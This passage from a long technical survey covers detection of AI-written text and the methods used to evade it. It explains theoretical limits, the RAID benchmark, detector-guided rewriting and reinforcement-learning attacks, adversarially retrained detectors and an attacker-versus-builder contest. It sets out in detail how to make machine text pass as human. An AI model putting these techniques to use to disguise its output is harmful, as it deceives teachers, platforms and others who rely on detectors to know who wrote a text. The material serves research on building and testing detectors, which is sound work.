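There is also evidence against the assumption. Developers train chat models to give helpful answers, not to imitate the average writer. In Dugan and colleagues' tests, Binoculars caught 99.7% of text from three chat models and 72.4% of text from three less useful models trained only to continue text, with both groups using the same random method of choosing words. An attacker could still train a model specifically to imitate people, and the bound would apply to its output too.

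The bound also assumes that the detector uses only the text. Krishna and colleagues correctly argue that it does not cover their defence, because a company with a record of its machine's output could recognise that output even if the machine wrote exactly like a person. A watermark avoids the limit differently, by making M unlike H for anyone who knows the green lists.

### More text, more evidence

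Within weeks, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) published the main reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accepted the inequality but objected to judging a source by one text. A social media account, for example, may have hundreds of posts. If one source wrote all of them, the detector can compare the probability of the whole collection under M and under H, and the distance between M and H is larger for collections than for single texts.

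In the three-text world, two independent texts from the same source can form nine possible pairs. A human produces the pair A, A with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the machine produces it with probability 0.09. Adding up the absolute differences for all nine pairs and halving the total gives a TV of 0.28, which raises the ceiling on AUROC from 0.68 to 0.74. With a hundred texts, TV is at least 0.95.

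In general, the distance for n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − ε)),

where TV is the distance for a single text. Halving that distance makes the task four times as demanding, but as long as it isn't zero, enough text will always be sufficient in principle. A longer text helps for the same reason, though less than the formula suggests, because the sentences of one essay are not independent. The paper has a second formula for dependent samples, which requires more of them.

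The team supported this with experiments on GPT-2 text. When a simple word-count classifier judged two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is suspiciously large, because the expected figure would be about 0.81 if the classifier's scores followed bell curves and the second passage added as much evidence as the first. Some of the gain could come from the design of the test, since pairing passages creates many more training examples and may have put the same passage into both training and test pairs. In other experiments, AUROC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the text got longer. Paraphrasing lowered the scores by about 15%, but longer texts remained easier to detect.

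The two teams disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that the original result did not account for the number and length of available texts. This matters when more text can be collected, as when a platform suspects an account of being a bot and can gather more of its posts. A teacher with one essay doesn't have that option, and the student's earlier essays help only if the same source wrote them all. The assumption of a single source also fails when someone mixes their own writing with a model's.

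Both arguments concern the best possible detector, which would use the exact probability of every text under M and H. No real detector has access to these probabilities, so one could perform badly even where TV is close to 1. Even the best possible detector does not always reach the upper bound on AUROC. In the three-text world, it ranks C as most machine-like, then B, then A, and its AUROC is 0.63, below the bound of 0.68. This contradicts the statement by Chakraborty and colleagues that the ideal detector attains the bound for any pair of distributions.

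H and M also vary. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had four language model families write Russian texts on 45 tasks and varied only the wording of the instructions. Although every text was machine-written, changing the wording changed the results of all four scoring methods. Scores from three methods shifted in one direction, and scores from the fourth shifted in the other. A single figure for the distance between "human" and "machine" writing would hide such differences.

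### The RAID benchmark

By 2024, most developers were still testing their detectors on data they had chosen themselves. Dugan and colleagues built RAID so that everyone could use the same test. They took about 15,000 human documents of eight kinds, including news, recipes, poems and Reddit posts, and had 11 language models write texts with the same titles. They varied how the models chose each word and then applied 11 attacks, which produced more than six million texts in total. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the detector and had only one attempt.

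The team tested 12 detectors, four of them commercial. For each kind of document, they set the threshold to flag 5% of human texts, which is five times more lenient than the 1% used for DIPPER. These are some of the resulting detection rates:

| Detector | No attack | DIPPER | Synonyms | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 37.7% | 99.1% |
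| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6% | 71.8% | 34.0% | 51.4% | 98.9% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 59.3% | 82.2% |
| OpenAI's large RoBERTa detector | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 21.3% | 99.9% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Originality (commercial) | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 9.3% | 4.9% |

No attack worked on every detector. Replacing words with synonyms cut the detection rate of Binoculars almost in half but made Originality more accurate. RADAR, which was trained against a paraphraser, lost little performance under any of the rewording attacks. GPTZero scored the same 66.2% under four character and spacing attacks, which suggests that it was cleaning the text before analyzing it.

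Zero-width spaces usually pushed detectors' accuracy to one extreme or the other, and Dugan and colleagues did not establish why. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT may have scored near-perfectly because a language model soon learns to expect the repeated invisible character, which makes the text look extremely predictable. If so, they would also flag human text containing the same characters as machine-written.

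DIPPER had almost no effect on Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, though it had a large effect on DetectGPT a year earlier. Shill and Nandi also found a small effect on Binoculars in 2026. The RAID team used a weaker version of the attack, without reordering. DIPPER is also a language model, so its output is still machine text. Dugan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's detector did better on the paraphrased text because DIPPER was based on a model from the same period as GPT-2, trained on similar data, and so moved the text closer to what the detector was trained to recognise.

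Homoglyphs had a smaller effect on Binoculars here than in Creo and Pudasaini's SilverSpeak, where the detector flagged at most 6% of machine texts when every possible letter was replaced. SilverSpeak used the detector's much stricter default threshold, so a smaller change in a text's score was enough to avoid detection.

Some detectors failed even without an attack. RADAR caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews. Many language models have a setting that discourages them from repeating words, and turning it on made their text much harder to detect. This setting could lower Binoculars' detection rate more than any of the 11 attacks. With random word choice, the rate on the three models without chat training fell from 72.4% to 0.6%. ZeroGPT, a commercial service, had a false positive rate of at least 16.9% at every threshold. Dugan and colleagues oppose using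 detectors to punish anyone until such problems are solved.

All of these scores, like those for SilverSpeak and DIPPER, are now historical. The RAID team generated its machine texts in November 2023 and queried the commercial detectors in January 2024, and every text was in English. The results still show that a detector's weaknesses depend on its type and training data. This variation makes it hard to attack an unknown detector in a single attempt, so Dugan and colleagues expected attackers to query detectors repeatedly.

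## Rewriting models trained against detectors, 2024 to 2026

DIPPER paraphrases text without consulting a detector. This approach often fails against newer detectors and can even make the text easier to detect. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had a general-purpose language model reword 2,000 machine texts. RADAR's detection rate at 1% false positives rose from 12.4% to 14.0%, and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.87, probably because the paraphraser was newer than the models that wrote the originals and produced more predictable text. Average perplexity fell from 14.9 to 9.3, while human texts averaged 15.0.

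Baidya and colleagues also found that light rewording by a small model made ChatGPT's answers easier to detect. After a second, heavier rewording meant to make the answers sound conversational, every detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.857 on one of the two sets of questions.

From 2024, researchers increasingly built attacks that use a detector's score to decide how to change the text. Some use the score for every word, while others use it only to train a rewriting model, which can then work without a detector.

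### Replacing words with a surrogate's help

TextFooler queries its target about a thousand times per text. Zhou, He and Sun (2024), in *Humanizing Machine-Generated Content*, moved this work to a surrogate, which they trained to reproduce the target's verdicts on a large set of texts. Because they controlled the surrogate, they could read its gradients and rank each word w by

I(w) = (1 − α)G(w) + αP(w),

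where G(w) is the size of the gradient at that word, P(w) is the rise in the text's perplexity when the program deletes the word, and α sets the balance between them. A BERT-style model suggests replacements for the top-ranked words. The program keeps those that lower the surrogate's score and pass checks on grammar and meaning.

With full access to a detector of ChatGPT answers, the attack cut AUROC from 0.996 to 0.511, close to chance. When it targeted CheckGPT through a surrogate model, 46% of the machine texts that CheckGPT had caught passed as human, compared with 22% for DIPPER. But the surrogate was trained on CheckGPT's verdicts on 720,000 texts, and a commercial service would probably notice that many queries.

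*RAFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model only to choose which words to replace. One version selects the 10% of words to which a language model assigns the highest probability. GPT-3.5 generates alternatives for each word, and the program queries the target detector to find the one that lowers the detector's score most. On news articles, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.0006.

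An AUROC that close to zero means nearly every altered text scored as more human than nearly every real human text. A detector that also flagged texts with implausibly human scores might therefore catch the attack.

Choosing which words to replace mattered about as much as using the target detector's score. When the program replaced predictable words without using Fast-DetectGPT's scores, AUROC was still only 0.003, compared with 0.751 when it chose the words at random. The most resistant detector was Raidar, which has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much changes. Its AUROC on the same articles fell from 0.77 to between 0.60 and 0.70.

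RAFT at least doubled the perplexity of the news articles, and some of its replacements were wrong. One article said a crash had "claimed the lives" of two children, which RAFT changed to "claimed the deaths of two young minors". Wang and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare altered texts with human ones. The workers preferred the human text in 185 judgements, had no preference in 182 and never preferred the altered text. These figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that the two were indistinguishable.

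### Choosing each next word

Cheng and colleagues' attack steers a paraphraser while it writes. At each step, the paraphraser lists the most probable next tokens. A guide detector scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the attack keeps the candidate whose text the detector scores as most human.

Suppose a draft begins "The results" and the most likely next words are "demonstrate", "show" and "suggest". If the guide scores the three continuations at 0.81, 0.64 and 0.70, the program writes "show", which has the lowest score, even if "demonstrate" was more probable. The attack requires no training, but the guide may have to score dozens of candidates for every token.

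These are some of the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, with OpenAI's large RoBERTa detector as the guide. MAGE is a classifier trained on a varied collection of human and machine texts, and the test texts came from the same collection.

| Detector | Original | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's large RoBERTa detector (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
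| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| Watermark with changing green lists | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Watermark with one fixed green list | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% |

Across eight detectors, the guided attack cut the detection rate by an average of 87.88%, compared with 30.27% for plain paraphrasing. These are relative reductions; the mean detection rate fell from 47% to 8%. RADAR's detection rate fell from 12.4% to 4.4%, a relative reduction of 64%, but its AUROC did not fall.

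GPT-4o rated the guided paraphrases 4.48 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.75 for the plain ones. Cheng and colleagues used only automatic judges.

### Gradients through blended words

Gradient attacks fail on text because a small step from one word's vector rarely reaches another word. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the gradient to adjust a rewriting model instead of the text.

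The rewriting model would normally pick one token at each position, but a tiny change in its probabilities usually leaves that choice the same, so the detector's score has no useful gradient. During training, GradEscape instead gives the detector an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

e = the sum over all tokens v of p(v) × w(v),

where p(v) is the token's probability and w(v) its vector in the detector. Take "big" at (2.0, 1.0) and "large" at (2.4, 1.2), with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The average is (2.12, 1.06). No word has this vector, but it moves smoothly as the probabilities change, so the gradient shows whether making "large" more likely would lower the score. Once trained, the model writes real words as usual.

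Training minimises

L = αL₁ + βL₂ + (1 − α − β)L₃.

L₁ penalises changes to the wording, L₂ penalises changes to the meaning, and L₃ falls as the detector becomes more confident that a human wrote the text. The weights α and β set how far the model may depart from the original. The training data contains only machine-written texts.

Meng and colleagues built a surrogate for detectors they could only query. They first inferred the target's likely tokenizer, and therefore the type of model, from how its score changed when they made small changes in formatting. They then trained the surrogate on the target's answers to 2,000 queries. In laboratory tests, this approach was about 90% as effective as full access.

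The team also attacked two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr, on two types of text each. The attack evaded Sapling 45% of the time on one type and 58% on the other, and it evaded Scribbr 66% and 79% of the time. The queries to Sapling cost about $10 for each type of text, and training the rewriting model took less than 50 minutes. The rewrites kept most of the original wording, but their perplexity at least doubled.

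Meng and colleagues blame the detectors' training data, in which human texts are more colloquial and contain more spelling mistakes than machine texts. They tried to remove these differences by having a language model rewrite every text before it reached the detector, in training and in use. This reduced evasion to below 20% on news and below 10% in most other tests. However, false positives rose from 0.6% to 10.0% on answers to questions and from 14.8% to 64.3% on news, so the defence would wrongly flag too many people.

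### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. For an input x, a preferred text y₁ and a rejected text y₂, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))]).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy made before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model is held to the copy. The loss falls when the preferred text gains more probability, relative to π₀, than the rejected text does. Companies normally use this method to make assistants more helpful, with people or another model choosing the better text, but an attacker can use a detector to choose instead.

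*Humanizing the Machine* (2024) introduced HUMPA, which tunes a small language model in this way and uses it to adjust a much larger model's word choices as that model writes. The attacker needs access to the larger model's word probabilities but does not have to retrain it. The attack also worked when the small model had trained on text from a different field. *Residuals of Humanity* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) reports that HUMPA reduced AUROC by an average of 70.4% and that stronger tuning can lower text quality.

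Gu, Li and Hu (2026), in *MASH*, treat evasion as a change of style from machine to human. Matching pairs of machine and human texts are scarce, so the team made them in reverse:

1. A language model rewrites human texts in a machine style.
2. A small model learns to turn these rewrites back into the human originals.
3. Preference training uses the human original as the preferred text. The rejected text is the small model's own attempt, provided the target detector still flags it.
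4. A larger model then polishes awkward sentences, and the program accepts each change only if the detector's verdict stays "human".

In the third step, the detector's score decides which attempts serve as bad examples but does not appear in the loss.

MASH's average success rate was 92% overall and 89% against the commercial detectors Writer and Scribbr. Its lowest rates were on Reuters news, at 66% against Writer and 59% against Scribbr. It succeeded at least 99% of the time on science and engineering texts, but those rewrites also had the lowest BERTScore, about 0.78, compared with at least 0.86 on the other types of text. MASH may therefore have evaded detection on these texts partly by changing their meaning more.

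### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a text and receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded texts more likely. Two attacks from 2026, SHADE and StealthRL, generate several texts for each input and compare their rewards. A text with reward r has an advantage of

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If four attempts earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is 0.4, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely.

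Tommasel and Rodriguez built SHADE for a contest in which entrants generate text to fool detectors they cannot see. They trained it against a surrogate based on a leading detector from 2025. The reward for a text y is

r(y) = 1 − D(y),

where D(y) is the surrogate's probability that a machine wrote y. A text that the surrogate scores at 0.9 earns 0.1, and one it scores at 0.2 earns 0.8.

This reward doesn't measure meaning or quality, so gibberish that fools the surrogate would score as well as good prose that does. Training therefore subtracts a penalty, β × KL(π‖π₀), where the KL divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The model kept repeating the same tokens without the penalty, but it could not learn to evade the surrogate when the penalty was large.

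With a small penalty, the surrogate classified 65 of 66 texts (98.5%) as human, compared with one of 66 (1.5%) for the original model. But SHADE could make up to ten attempts at each text and use the surrogate to choose among them. With one attempt per text, only 39 of 66 (59.1%) passed.

SHADE's texts were also shorter and simpler. Average length fell from 551 to 374 words, vocabulary was less varied, and the rate of repeated three-word sequences more than doubled. The shorter length may itself have helped the texts evade detection, since short texts give a detector less evidence.

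Two versions of SHADE ranked only sixth and seventh in the contest. They had evaded the surrogate on 98.5% and 80.3% of texts, but their contest scores were almost the same, so much of the better version's advantage was apparently specific to the surrogate.

Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, tried to avoid this by training against two different detectors, OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier and Fast-DetectGPT. StealthRL rewrites an existing text, and its reward is

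R(x, y) = αR₁(y) + βR₂(x, y).

R₁ is higher when the two detectors score the rewrite y as more human, and R₂ measures how close y is in meaning to the original x. StealthRL gives R₁ much more weight than R₂ and also penalises drift from the original model. After training, it rewrites each text once without querying the detectors again.

At a 1% false positive rate, four detectors detected an average of 2.4% of 14,656 machine texts. Of the two detectors not used in training, Binoculars detected 0.2% and MAGE detected 8.9%.

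Ranganath and Ramesh report an attack success rate of 97.6%, but they count every machine text that passes as human, including those that would have passed without rewriting. Counting those texts probably raises the rate a lot, because the RoBERTa detector caught only 16.3% of unaltered texts in Cheng and colleagues' sample from the same collection. The version of Binoculars that Ranganath and Ramesh tested used two small GPT-2 models.

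### Models without instruction tuning

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a base model. They then train it to answer requests as an assistant, a step called instruction tuning. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that two leading commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, usually misclassify the output of base models as human writing.

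The team took the first sentence of each of 256 human and 256 machine texts, had several models continue it, and submitted only the continuations. These are the average probabilities of human authorship for Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, when a human had written the opening sentence:

| Version of the model | GPTZero | Pangram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

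The gap was similar for machine-written openings and for Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. In another test, the researchers further trained the instruction-tuned models on ordinary web text. The detectors then rated the models' output as much more human, although the training did not use a detector.

These results suggest that the detectors respond largely to patterns that models acquire in instruction tuning, and less to properties common to all machine text. This is possibly because people mostly submit text from chat assistants, so developers have less need to train detectors on anything else. Dugan and colleagues had found a smaller gap of the same kind with Binoculars.

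Xu and colleagues used this finding to build an attack that doesn't use a detector. They had a language model paraphrase human passages, then trained other models on 11,757 pairs of passages and paraphrases to recover the original from the paraphrase. The trained models rewrote machine text in up to ten rounds. With each round, GPTZero and Pangram tended to rate the text as more human, but its meaning drifted further from the original. The method worked with base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families.

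It failed on GPT-4.1-nano, which Xu and colleagues could train only through OpenAI's service. The rewrites kept the original meaning, but both detectors still classified them as machine text. The team suspects that the service preserves or adds assistant training, but could not check this.

In one example, the original news story described a police training exercise and mentioned a controversy in 2016. After ten rounds, the rewrite dated the controversy to November 2018 and added a quotation in which the police said they were "appalled". The language model that judged the rewrites still gave this one 9 out of 10 for preserving meaning. Later audits checked facts more directly.

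Few academics test commercial detectors on this scale, partly because of the cost. The team's use of GPTZero and Pangram would have cost about $11,000 at list prices, but both companies gave the researchers free access.

### Transfer between detectors

The attacks differ in how much help they need from a detector and in how well they work on others.

| Attack | Detector access | Training | Results beyond the detector used for guidance | Loss of quality |
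| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Target's verdicts on 720,000 texts | A surrogate | 46% success against the target | Perplexity rises by about 6 |
| RAFT | Target's score for each replacement | None | Reported to transfer to other public detectors | Perplexity at least doubles on news |
| Adversarial Paraphrasing | A guide's score for every candidate token | None | Large falls on seven other detectors | Quality rating 4.48, against 4.75 for plain paraphrase |
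| GradEscape | Gradients, or 2,000 answers from the target | Under 50 minutes | 45% to 79% evasion of two commercial detectors | Perplexity at least doubles in the commercial tests |
| HUMPA | Detector preferences, plus the generator's word probabilities | Tuning a small model | Works across subject areas | Worse with stronger tuning |
| MASH | Target's scores or verdicts | A small model on one graphics card | From trained classifiers to Binoculars, but not the reverse | BERTScore as low as 0.78 |
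| StealthRL | Scores from two public detectors | A 4-billion-parameter model on 10,000 texts | Works on two other public detectors, fails on GPTZero and Pangram | Readable, with some loss of meaning |
| SHADE | One surrogate's scores | Full retraining of a 3-billion-parameter model | Sixth and seventh in the contest | A third shorter, and more repetitive |
| Repeated paraphrasing (Xu and colleagues) | None | Light tuning on 11,757 pairs | Works on GPTZero and Pangram | Meaning drifts with each round |

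Cheng and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between detectors because every good detector has to recognise human writing to avoid false positives, so text that one detector scores as more human should also score as more human on the rest. Their results and StealthRL's fit this explanation when the detectors are public.

MASH trained against a classifier such as RoBERTa also evaded Binoculars, but MASH trained against Binoculars did not evade the classifiers. Gu and colleagues think that evading a classifier also removes the statistical patterns that Binoculars measures. Evading Binoculars may not be enough to evade a classifier, which can use many other features of style. Subject matter also limited transfer, and success fell almost to zero in tests that paired Reuters news with other types of text.

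Attacks seem to transfer much less well from public detectors to commercial ones. StealthRL almost eliminated detection by four public detectors, but in Xu and colleagues' tests it could not evade GPTZero or Pangram to a useful degree while preserving meaning. GradEscape and MASH evaded commercial services, but both had learned from the outputs of the service they attacked. The exception is repeated paraphrasing, which exploits a weakness that GPTZero and Pangram already had.

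Attacks also tend to look less effective when other researchers test them. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, GradEscape's success rate averaged 25% against a RoBERTa detector and 72% against Binoculars, while MASH averaged about 90% or more against each.

A detector retrained to resist one attack model may still be vulnerable to another. Meng and colleagues retrained a detector on 200 texts from one GradEscape model, which cut that model's evasion rate to 11%. A second GradEscape model, which differed only because of randomness in training, still evaded the retrained detector 71% of the time.

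## Retrained detectors and the attacks that survive them, 2025 to 2026

Meng and colleagues retrained a detector on one fixed attack. Developers can instead improve an attacker and a detector in turn, as with RADAR and its paraphraser, so that the detector keeps training on texts that exploit its latest weaknesses. Two newer systems, GREATER and REACT, use word replacement and rewriting by a general-purpose language model.

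### Improving the attacker and the detector in turn

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, built GREATER around an attacker that sees the detector's verdicts but not its internals. It takes its gradients from a surrogate and alters each machine text in four steps:

1. A small scoring network estimates how much each word matters to the verdict.
2. The attacker shifts the vectors of the most important words in the direction that changes the surrogate's output most. It then converts each shifted vector into a list of real words with the same part of speech as the original.
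3. It replaces the words one at a time, most important first, until the detector's verdict changes to "human".
4. It puts each original word back in turn, and leaves it there if the verdict is still "human".

For a machine text x and its altered version x′, the detector then minimises

L = −log P(machine | x) − log P(machine | x′).

If the detector gives the original a probability of 0.99 and the altered text 0.20, the two terms are 0.01 and 1.61, so nearly all the correction comes from the altered text. The attacker's scoring network and the detector both learn at every training step, so the altered texts start easy to detect and get harder.

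The team tested GREATER on eleven ways of editing, paraphrasing or prompting and on six attacks that search for damaging word replacements. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Attack | No defence | Trained on edited texts | Trained on paraphrases | RADAR | GREATER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed small edits | 34.7% | 4.6% | 32.3% | 18.8% | 8.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 70.6% | 54.7% | 6.3% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
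| TextFooler | 72.3% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| GREATER's own attacker | 96.6% | 87.1% | 84.3% | 71.0% | 46.1% |
| Average of all 17 | 45.2% | 37.5% | 35.9% | 18.6% | 5.5% |

Training on edited texts protected the detector against edits but not paraphrasing, while training on paraphrases protected it against paraphrasing but not edits. Zhai and colleagues had found a similar limit when they trained an attribution model on the output of a different obfuscation program from the one the attacker used. GREATER protected its detector against a much wider range of attacks, even though its attacker only replaces words.

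Li and colleagues report that GREATER improves on the best earlier defence, OUTFOX, by 0.67 percentage points. This understates the improvement, because OUTFOX faced only the eleven edits and rewrites among the 17 attacks. Those eleven succeeded on average 6.2% of the time against OUTFOX and 1.8% against GREATER. Of the defences that faced all 17 attacks, the next best after GREATER let through 15.7%.

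But GREATER's own attacker still succeeded almost half the time, though it needed about 190 queries per text instead of 63. An attacker who adapts to the retrained detector therefore succeeds far more often than the 5.5% average. None of the 17 attacks used a rewriting model trained against a detector, such as GradEscape. The benefit also depended on the network. With ALBERT Large, a small network, paraphrasing still succeeded 43.4% of the time after training. Attack success rates count only machine texts, so they don't measure whether a retrained detector wrongly flags more human texts.

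### Training with few examples

GREATER needs a lot of labelled text. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) presents REACT, which is designed for developers who have only 32 to 256 labelled examples. Given 64 labelled examples from the RAID benchmark, earlier detectors, including RADAR and GREATER, fell close to chance when a language model rewrote the test texts to sound human.

REACT's attacker keeps a pool of texts that a surrogate detector scores by how machine-like they are. To rewrite a passage, the attacker gives a small language model the most human-like text in the pool to imitate and the most machine-like one to avoid. It adds each rewrite to the pool, so later rewrites have better examples. The detector trains on the originals and the rewrites. A second term in its loss pulls the vectors of an original and its rewrite together if both count as machine text, and pushes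 them apart if a human wrote the original.

Duan and colleagues tested REACT on four datasets. Its average F1 was 93.7, compared with 88.8 for GREATER, the next best. They also tried four attacks: small modifications, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and rewriting to sound human. The attacks' average success rate against REACT was 10.0%, 3.7 points lower than against the best rival in each setting.

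A developer with very little data may still do better with a detector that needs no training. On RAID, Fast-DetectGPT, one such detector, was correct about 86% of the time. REACT reached 79% with 32 training examples and 85% with 64, and did better than Fast-DetectGPT only with 128.

Ordinary adversarial training, which uses attacks fixed in advance, seems to work least well against changes to whole sentences. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, trained a detector on texts with altered characters, words and sentences. It handled typing errors and similar noise, but its detection rate at 1% false positives fell to 48.8% on attacks such as paraphrasing. The team then added a program that converts each text to a standard form and gives the detector a measure of how much the text changed. This raised the rate to 82.6%. Both figures are imprecise, because the test set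 had only about 109 human articles and a 1% false positive rate corresponds to roughly one of them.

### The Voight-Kampff contest

In these studies, the same team chose the attacks and built the defence, but the Voight-Kampff contest separates the two jobs. PAN, which had earlier run the author obfuscation competitions, invites "builders" to submit detectors. ELOQUENT, a series of contests on the quality of language models, invites "breakers" to submit machine texts that might fool those detectors. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), PAN conceived the contest in 2024 as a successor to its authorship verification contests.

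The first edition was easy for the detectors. Each received one human text and one machine-written text and had to pick out the human one. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best of the 30 submitted detectors were robust under most conditions. They had the most trouble with very short texts, unexpected languages and look-alike characters. Only three teams entered as breakers. The best attack scored 0.049 according to *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026), or 0.056 according to *Fake It ’Til You Make It Human* (Creo, Hormazábal-Lagos and colleagues, 2025), on a scale where 0 means the detectors performed perfectly.

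In 2025 the detectors had to judge one text at a time, and the best attack scored 0.654. Vachharajani (2025), in *Literal Re-translation as a Method for AI Text Disguise and Detection Evasion*, had a language model write each text in Hindi and translate it word for word into English. Translation alone did not work well. The winning version also told the model to leave in mistakes and awkward phrasing, and one of its texts, a scam letter, says that a family killed in a gas explosion "became heavenly".

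The organisers calculated the score of 0.654 by averaging several measures of the detectors' performance on the attacker's texts and subtracting the result from 1, so it is not the share of texts that fooled the detectors. Vachharajani lists four of these measures, which add up to 1.728, and reports an average of 0.346, which is the total divided by five. The average therefore apparently included AUROC as a zero, although AUROC is undefined for a set without human texts. Dividing by four would give an average of 0.432 and an attack score of 0.568.

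The organisers later corrected an error in how they had scored the breakers' texts. In the corrected results, the detectors missed an average of 62.5% of the winning texts (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*). The breakers still did much better than in 2024, but part of the thirteenfold rise in their score came from the harder task and the scoring.

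Creo and colleagues came second by generating text in one of nine languages and translating it into English in the style of a non-native speaker. The detectors missed 60.9% of these texts on average. They missed 42.8% of the texts in which the team had replaced characters with look-alikes, but only 8.1% of the texts written in the voice of a detailed invented person. Creo and colleagues suggest that detectors handle artificial noise poorly but have learned to recognise a model's imitation of human writing.

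The best detector in the contest was mdok, by Macko, Moro and Srba, who retrained a language model with 14 billion parameters as a classifier. They replaced letters with look-alikes in some of the training texts, then kept the version of the model that did best on 2,000 texts from 18 other datasets. Across the whole contest, mdok missed 1.8% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. Unlike most of its rivals, it also did well on the breakers' texts. Only eight of the 24 submitted detectors beat the organisers' simple classifier based on word counts.

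DIPPER was the only attack that often evaded mdok, which missed 42% of the DIPPER paraphrases. However, the organisers couldn't get DIPPER to produce satisfactory text, and some of its output had degenerated into repeated punctuation or random tokens. The contest also included human essays from Brennan and colleagues' experiment on manual disguise and from its later replication. Most detectors still classified the disguised essays as human.

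According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), the models that wrote that edition's machine texts were instructed to imitate a particular human author.

### Retraining against the 2025 winner

Galat and Rizoiu, who entered the 2026 contest as breakers, first tested whether the 2025 attacks would work on a detector that had already been trained on them. They had four language models write about each of 66 topics in five ways, including both translation methods, which gave 1,320 texts. They measured the fool rate, which is the share of machine texts that a detector classifies as human. Unlike the attack success rate, the fool rate includes texts that the detector would have classified as human without an attack.

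A RoBERTa detector trained on the 2025 contest data classified 96% to 99% of the winning method's texts as human when Claude, GPT or Gemini had written them, and 57% when the smaller model Qwen had. Binoculars was much less affected, classifying the method's texts as human only 4 to 10 percentage points more often than ordinary machine output.

The researchers then trained a larger RoBERTa model on their own machine texts and on human texts from the contest. They based the procedure on mdok's but used a much smaller network. To keep the test fair, they scored each text with a version of the detector that had not been trained on that genre. The winning method's fool rate fell to 2.5% or less for all four models.

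For Claude, the method's fool rate against the retrained detector was 2.5%, 71 points lower than for Claude's ordinary output, so the detector must have passed about 73% of the ordinary texts as human-written. The same calculation gives 51% to 77% across the four models. If these figures are right, retraining stopped the 2025 attack but left a detector that missed most undisguised machine text. However, the paper's numbers are not entirely consistent. It gives the original RoBERTa detector's average score for ordinary Claude texts as about 1.00, meaning certainly machine-written, but its table implies that this detector passed 28% of them.

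### Old-fashioned prose

Galat and Rizoiu next looked for attacks that would survive retraining. They tested the attacks on 20 topics from the 2026 contest, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the only generator. The main target was a second version of the retrained detector, built to test how well it handled kinds of attack that were not in its training data. This version classified only 1.5% of the texts from the 2025 winning method as human.

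When Claude wrote in the style of an early-twentieth-century English novel, the fool rate was 64.0%. It rose to 79.8% when Claude first wrote a period paragraph on a related theme and then matched its style. The rate was 48.3% for imitations of old translations of Russian novels and 39.5% for imitations of academic English written by non-native speakers.

A distinctive style alone was not enough to fool the detector. Texts in the manner of W. G. Sebald, whose prose sounds old-fashioned, fooled it 74.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for texts in the manner of Jorge Luis Borges.

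Other language models also rated the refined period texts as more natural than the 2025 winner's. They gave the period texts an average probability of human authorship of 0.535, compared with 0.30 for the 2025 method, 0.54 for Claude's ordinary output and 0.76 for real human writing. The test doesn't measure how well the style suits the subject, and a teacher would notice an essay on a modern subject that was written like an Edwardian novel.

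Adding about 1,000 passages from old books to the detector's human examples raised the refined attack's fool rate to 84.6%. The researchers had predicted that it would fall to 20% or less. They think the extra passages trained the detector to accept period prose as human, but not to tell real period prose from a model's imitation.

Finally, they took the opposite approach, giving Claude five human passages per topic from the contest's training data and telling it to match the passages' voice, vocabulary and natural imperfections. They predicted that at least 85% of the resulting texts would fool the detector trained with the added period prose, but 0.0% did.

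### Is it better to leave the training data or to imitate it?

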